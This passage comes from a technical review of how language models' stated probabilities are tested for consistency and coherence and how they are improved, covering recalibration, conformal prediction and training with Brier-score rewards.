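Shared context can also produce agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) simulated group discussions of a card puzzle with DeepSeek's chat model. When members couldn't see one another's messages, 4.7% of groups agreed on a wrong solution and 26.3% on the right one. When they could, these figures rose to 32.0% and 54.0%. Agreement became much more common but less reliable, as the share of unanimous groups that were wrong rose from about 15% to 37%.

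Coherence within one prompt is still useful to someone who needs a single table of forecasts whose numbers fit together. Andrews and Sarkar take their result as a sign that models can forecast more coherently when they consider related events. But this coherence doesn't show that a model will forecast coherently when it sees only one question.

### Tests that are too weak

Repeating the same question is a particularly weak test. Song and colleagues also tested Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and 12 models built to imitate it. One imitation, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, made the same choice in all eight identical requests for each of the 1,700 questions. But when the options appeared in different orders, it gave a wrong answer at least once to 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

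Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, Jev 1.14 got 113 questions wrong that it had previously got right and 120 right that it had previously got wrong, so its total score rose by only seven questions.

A consistency check can also miss failures if it tries too few option orders. Jev 1.14 failed 840 questions in the original order and 1,079 in at least one of the eight orders tested. Reversing the options accounted for 113 of the new failures, and the eighth order added eight. This decline suggests that further orders would reveal relatively few new failures, but the experiment tried only eight of the 40,320 possible orders for a question with eight options.

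A check can also miss violations if it uses sequences that are too short or too few tests. The forecaster who moves halfway toward each outcome gives HT and TH the same probability, 0.125, so only a test with at least three tosses can show that the forecaster's predictions depend on order. If a model violates a rule in 1% of cases, 50 independent tests have about a 60% chance of finding no violation, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 tests.

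Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events to a Dutch book test can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so a guaranteed profit of zero on a small set of events does not rule out a Dutch book on a larger set.

### False alarms

A model can fail an exchangeability test because order matters and its forecasts correctly reflect that. Suppose a pupil gets three exercises wrong and then three right. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.5 that the next answer will be right, whatever the order of these results. The forecaster who moves halfway toward each outcome gives 0.88, but would give 0.12 if the three right answers had come first. If the pupil is learning, the forecast that depends on order is better.

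Lu discusses processes in which earlier results affect later data, such as clinical trials that change how they assign treatments as results come in. He also shows that forecasts can be correct at every step even if the observed frequency never settles. For example, a coin's probability of heads could switch between 0.2 and 0.8, with each period twice as long as the last. A forecaster who knows the schedule gives the right probability every time, but the share of heads keeps swinging between about 0.4 and 0.6, so predictive resampling would never reach a limit.

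Some apparent effects of order are random variation. GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the six language models that Song and colleagues tested, lost 48% of its initially correct answers at least once when they changed the order, and 42% when they repeated the original order. So changing the order didn't cause most of the instability. Running many checks can also mislead, because a perfect forecaster with a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks will fail at least one 64% of the time.

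Researchers can avoid many false alarms by telling the model that the order carries no information and by comparing how much its answers change after reordering with how much they change when the same prompt is repeated. They also need to check that reordering preserves the meaning, since an option such as "both of the above" means something different in another position.

### How much a pass is worth

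The checks are still useful, because failing a coherence check proves that the forecasts contain an error. Replacing them with suitable coherent forecasts improves their total score whatever the outcome.

More coherent models also tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found this across 15 models, as Paleka and colleagues had with a different measure. But the relation depends on the check. Jev made the same choice in all eight identical requests on 84% to 85% of questions, more often than any of the six language models, yet it was right only about half the time, compared with 56% to 72% for the language models. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but were no more accurate on GPQA Diamond.

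This difference probably arises because bad forecasters can pass some checks much more easily than others. A model that always picks its most likely answer will repeat itself perfectly, even when its answers are wrong. Giving consistent probabilities to 14 overlapping events in separate sessions is harder, although a model that applied the same crude rule every time could still do it. Passing a check is therefore better evidence of forecasting skill when few bad forecasters would pass it. The correlation might also weaken if developers trained models specifically to pass the check.

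Even when agreement among answers is only weak evidence that they are right, it can help decide where to use computation. In Ding's data, a program that stopped sampling once the answers agreed needed 60% fewer samples than one that always took 50, and made no more errors.

| Check | What failure shows | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a question | The model has no settled answer | Whether the answer is right, and whether it survives a change of order or wording |
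| Polling several models | At least one model is wrong, if there is only one right answer | Mistakes that the models share |
| Reordering the options | The choice depends on presentation, if it changes more than under repetition | Errors that persist in every order, and orders not tried |
| Shuffling earlier outcomes | The forecaster is not exchangeable, which is an error only if order carries no information | Whether the forecaster has the martingale property, and whether its prior fits the data |
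| Martingale test | The forecaster is not exchangeable, and predictive resampling is unreliable | Dependence on order, calibration, and behavior on longer runs |
| Negation and paraphrase | At least one probability is wrong | Constant answers of 0.5, and conflicts among three or more events |
| Dutch book over a set of events | At least one probability is wrong, and some coherent set would score better whatever happens | Accuracy, and events outside the set |
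| All questions in one prompt | The model does not reconcile its numbers even when it sees them together | Whether its separate answers fit together |

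## How can elicited probabilities be corrected or trained?

Questions with known answers can reveal an error that all of a model's answers share, which a consistency check can't detect. Researchers use such questions to correct the probabilities a model has given, or to train the model to give better ones. Some have also proposed training models to be consistent, which doesn't require known answers.

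### Recalibration on labeled questions

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 75 of them are right. Recalibration replaces the 90% with a figure closer to 75%, using a formula fitted to questions with known answers. The simplest formula, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number T. It divides the log-odds of the stated probability p by T to give a corrected probability p′:

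ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T.

A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become √9 = 3 to 1, so the corrected probability is 0.75. This reduces the average log loss on the 100 answers from 0.65 to 0.56. T = 2 also changes 0.99 to 0.91 and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by an adjustable number a and then adds a second, b, so it can also move a probability of 0.5. Suppose the answers the model gives a 50% probability are right only 25% of the time. Setting a = 1 and b = −ln 3 divides all odds by three, which turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.5 into 0.25. Researchers usually choose the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the labeled questions.

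As long as T and a are positive, neither formula changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, so AUROC stays the same. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for every answer, recalibration can only replace that figure with the model's overall accuracy. Recalibration can also make coherent probabilities incoherent. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, correcting each separately with T = 2 gives 0.67, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1.17.

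The formula's only input is the stated probability, so it can't adjust to a new kind of question. On easier questions, where the model's 90% answers are right 90% of the time, lowering 90% to 75% makes the model underconfident. On harder questions, where those answers are right 40% of the time, the corrected figure is still 35 points too high.

More flexible corrections have the same problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. They then trained a second model of the same size to predict whether each answer was right. This reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.07 on HotpotQA, but only from 0.46 to 0.24 on six other sets of questions. A linear probe did worse, with an error of 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on the other sets.

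### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a corrected probability. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, such as 90% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure can work as follows:

1. Define a score that is high when an option looks wrong to the model, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that option.
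2. Compute the score of the correct option for each of 19 questions with known answers, and sort the scores.
3. Multiply 19 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18, and take the 18th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.35, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.91. The threshold is 0.72, so the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.28. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

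If the 19 questions and the new one are exchangeable, their 20 scores are too. If no scores tie, the score of the new question's correct option is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It falls at or below the threshold if it is among the 18 smallest, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. For a 95% guarantee, the threshold would be the largest score, 0.91. A 99% guarantee would require at least 99 labeled questions, unless the set included every option.

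The guarantee requires the questions to be exchangeable but not the model's predictions, so even the forecaster who expects alternation could supply the probabilities. A badly calibrated model would also get the guarantee, though its sets might be too large to be useful. The researcher should still ask each question in a separate call, because a score may depend on its position if earlier questions remain in the context, even when the questions are exchangeable.

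The guarantee holds on average over cases, not for each one. If the model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, every option scores 0.75, and a threshold below that leaves the set empty. The sets might contain the right answer for 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones, which averages 90% if the two kinds are equally common. The guarantee also averages over the possible choices of labeled questions used to set the threshold. With 19 labeled questions, a threshold's long-run success rate has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points.

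The guarantee can therefore fail when the mix of questions changes. In the example, if 90% of the new questions were hard, the sets would contain the right answer only about 84% of the time. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* that this can happen even if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, because the threshold depends on the mix of inputs during calibration.

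They also prove that the probabilities conformal prediction assigns to ranks cannot in general be the predictions of an exchangeable forecaster who follows the standard rules of probability over an infinite sequence. A conformal set therefore can't replace a predictive distribution, which a user can update on new evidence or use for predictive resampling. Datta and colleagues recommend conformal prediction as a final check on a probability model.

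### Rewards for an accurate probability

Recalibration and conformal prediction leave the model unchanged, whereas training can change both its answers and its stated confidence. How these change depends on the reward.

Suppose a model's answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the model states a confidence of q. Its expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The first term on the right is zero only if q = 0.7, so stating any other probability makes the expected score worse. Stating 1.0 gives an expected score of 0.30. If the reward is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.7 whatever q is, so training on it does not favor stating 70% over 100%. It also encourages guessing, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while declining to answer gets 0.

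Rewarding only a good Brier score creates a different problem, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore add the two rewards together. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

c − (q − c)².

The table gives the expected reward for a model that states the true chance that its answer is right.

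| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier only | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

When the reward is correctness plus a Brier score, the model maximizes its expected reward for any answer by stating the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is then the square of that chance, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but if it replaced the Brier score, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a 0% chance. Damani and colleagues show that the combination works only with a bounded scoring rule, and log loss has no upper limit.

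One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions after removing one or both necessary passages from two thirds of them, so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
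| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets it did slightly better than the separate model that predicts correctness, but its calibration error of 0.21 is still large. The trained model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for always stating 62%, which is a less impressive result than the calibration error there suggests.

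The trained model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Telling it to skip the analysis raised its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Training on single answers also made the model's confidence more coherent. Its confidence in different answers to the same question should add up to no more than 100%. When several answers were sampled for each question, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets they were often higher, though less so than after training on correctness alone.

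Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and then writes a number from 0 to 100. Instead of sampling one number, the training program reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each number i and computes the expected Brier score,

Σ qᵢ × (c − i/100)².

If the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 90 or 50, the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. The model minimizes its expected loss by putting all the probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The researchers also trained on HotpotQA. The last two columns are averages over four other datasets, which cover math, trivia, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions.

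| Calibration error | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other sets, before | Other sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The results for Qwen show that training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. The rule ensures calibration only at the best possible outcome of training, which a particular model may not reach.

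### Models that only state high confidence

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can fail when a model almost never states low confidence. The model tries out answers and confidence levels, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. A model that rarely tries low confidence therefore has little chance to learn that it would earn more. In three recent reasoning models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5.

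The size of the effect follows from the signal used in this kind of training. For each confidence level, the signal is the probability that the model states it, multiplied by the difference between its expected reward and the model's average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 95% or 30%. Stating 30% gets a much better Brier score on average. But if the model states 30% only 1% of the time, the signal in its favor is about 25 times weaker than if it stated the two equally often.

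When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, calibration error fell, but the model's confidence became no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The researchers address this with a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence to the average of two numbers, the share of responses that were right and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the responses are right, the target is 0.8 for each right one and 0.3 for each wrong one, and the targets average 0.6. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be 0 or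 1. This training teaches the model to state low confidence in wrong responses without encouraging it to reproduce the reasoning in them.

| Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, math | AUROC, math | Calibration error, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
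| Both | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning improved the average results of all five versions of reinforcement learning tested, with no loss of accuracy. All the training questions were math problems, but calibration error fell even more in other subjects than in math. Stated confidence in those other subjects was still not very informative. The model with both kinds of training had a Brier score of 0.232 in them, only slightly better than the 0.248 it would get by always stating its average accuracy of 46%.

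### Teaching a model the results of repeated sampling

Sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so a model that could state the result of such sampling in a single response would be useful. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach this to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The author registered the method and success criteria before running the experiment.

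The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of right answers determined the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The paper calls this self-consistency, but counting right answers requires an answer key, while measuring how often the model's answers agree with each other does not.

The planned test failed. It trained the model only on the 1,107 questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered criteria, the project should have stopped. The paper attributes the failure to the selection of questions, which left almost no examples of low confidence, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

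The author then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC on the same 1,000 new questions rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on the model's token probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching targets to questions. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%.

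The trained model nearly always stated either 5% or 95%. Its 5% answers were right 22.3% of the time and its 95% answers 77.1% of the time. Temperature scaling with T = 2.4 would change the stated probabilities to 23% and 77%, although fitting T on the test questions would make the correction look better than it is. On exam questions from MMLU, AUROC reached only 0.616. The later result comes from one model and one training run, and according to the paper, it needs replication.

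### Coherence as a reward

All of these training methods need answers marked right or wrong, which aren't available for events that haven't happened yet. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a training signal that doesn't need them, the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book, which Andrews and Sarkar used to compare models. A program would generate events with known logical connections, ask the model for their probabilities, and penalize the model in proportion to the profit. The program could also describe the same events in several ways, and a second model could look for questions on which the first gives incoherent probabilities.

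Such training might help, because *Latent Coherence* found that persistent incoherence on an item is a sign of error. Andrews also cites Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts and found that its forecasts became more consistent, although the reward did not include consistency. But that experiment does not show that training for coherence improves accuracy. Andrews reports no training run and presents the penalty as a supplement to other training signals, because coherent probabilities can still be arbitrary.

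*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) argues that ordinary training on text can't make a model coherent across different wordings. Suppose two authors write equally often, and one asserts a claim that the other denies. The one who asserts it writes 60% of the texts in one style and 40% of those in another. A perfect predictor of these texts would affirm the claim with probability 0.6 when asked in the first style and 0.4 when asked in the second, and more training data of the same kind would not change this.

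Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on simple facts and penalized it for giving incoherent probabilities to a statement and its negation, or to the Russian and English formats of the same statement. The median profit that a bettor could guarantee against the model's probabilities on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model did no better than chance on simple inference questions.

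A penalty for incoherence can't prevent this on its own, because a model can also avoid the penalty by always answering 0.5 or by giving consistent but false answers. Some of Dragonevskiy's failed training runs ended with every probability near 0.5, and others ended with extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but unrelated to the truth. The self-consistency loss that Kim and colleagues used to reduce drift has the same weakness.

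Dragonevskiy then weakened the penalty and added a Brier score for statements known to be true or false. Eight of ten runs now met the registered standard for stability. The median profit on negations fell to 0.0015, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without either addition. The Brier score alone reduced the profit on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the differences between formats, so the penalty also contributed. However, the successful version was no longer label-free, because the Brier score requires known answers.

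The same settings worked less well on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Incoherence on negations disappeared, but one of four runs reached only 51% accuracy on new facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. The experiments used short statements built from templates, such as claims about which of two mountains is higher. They don't show whether the method would work for forecasts of future events, which are the reason a label-free reward is attractive.
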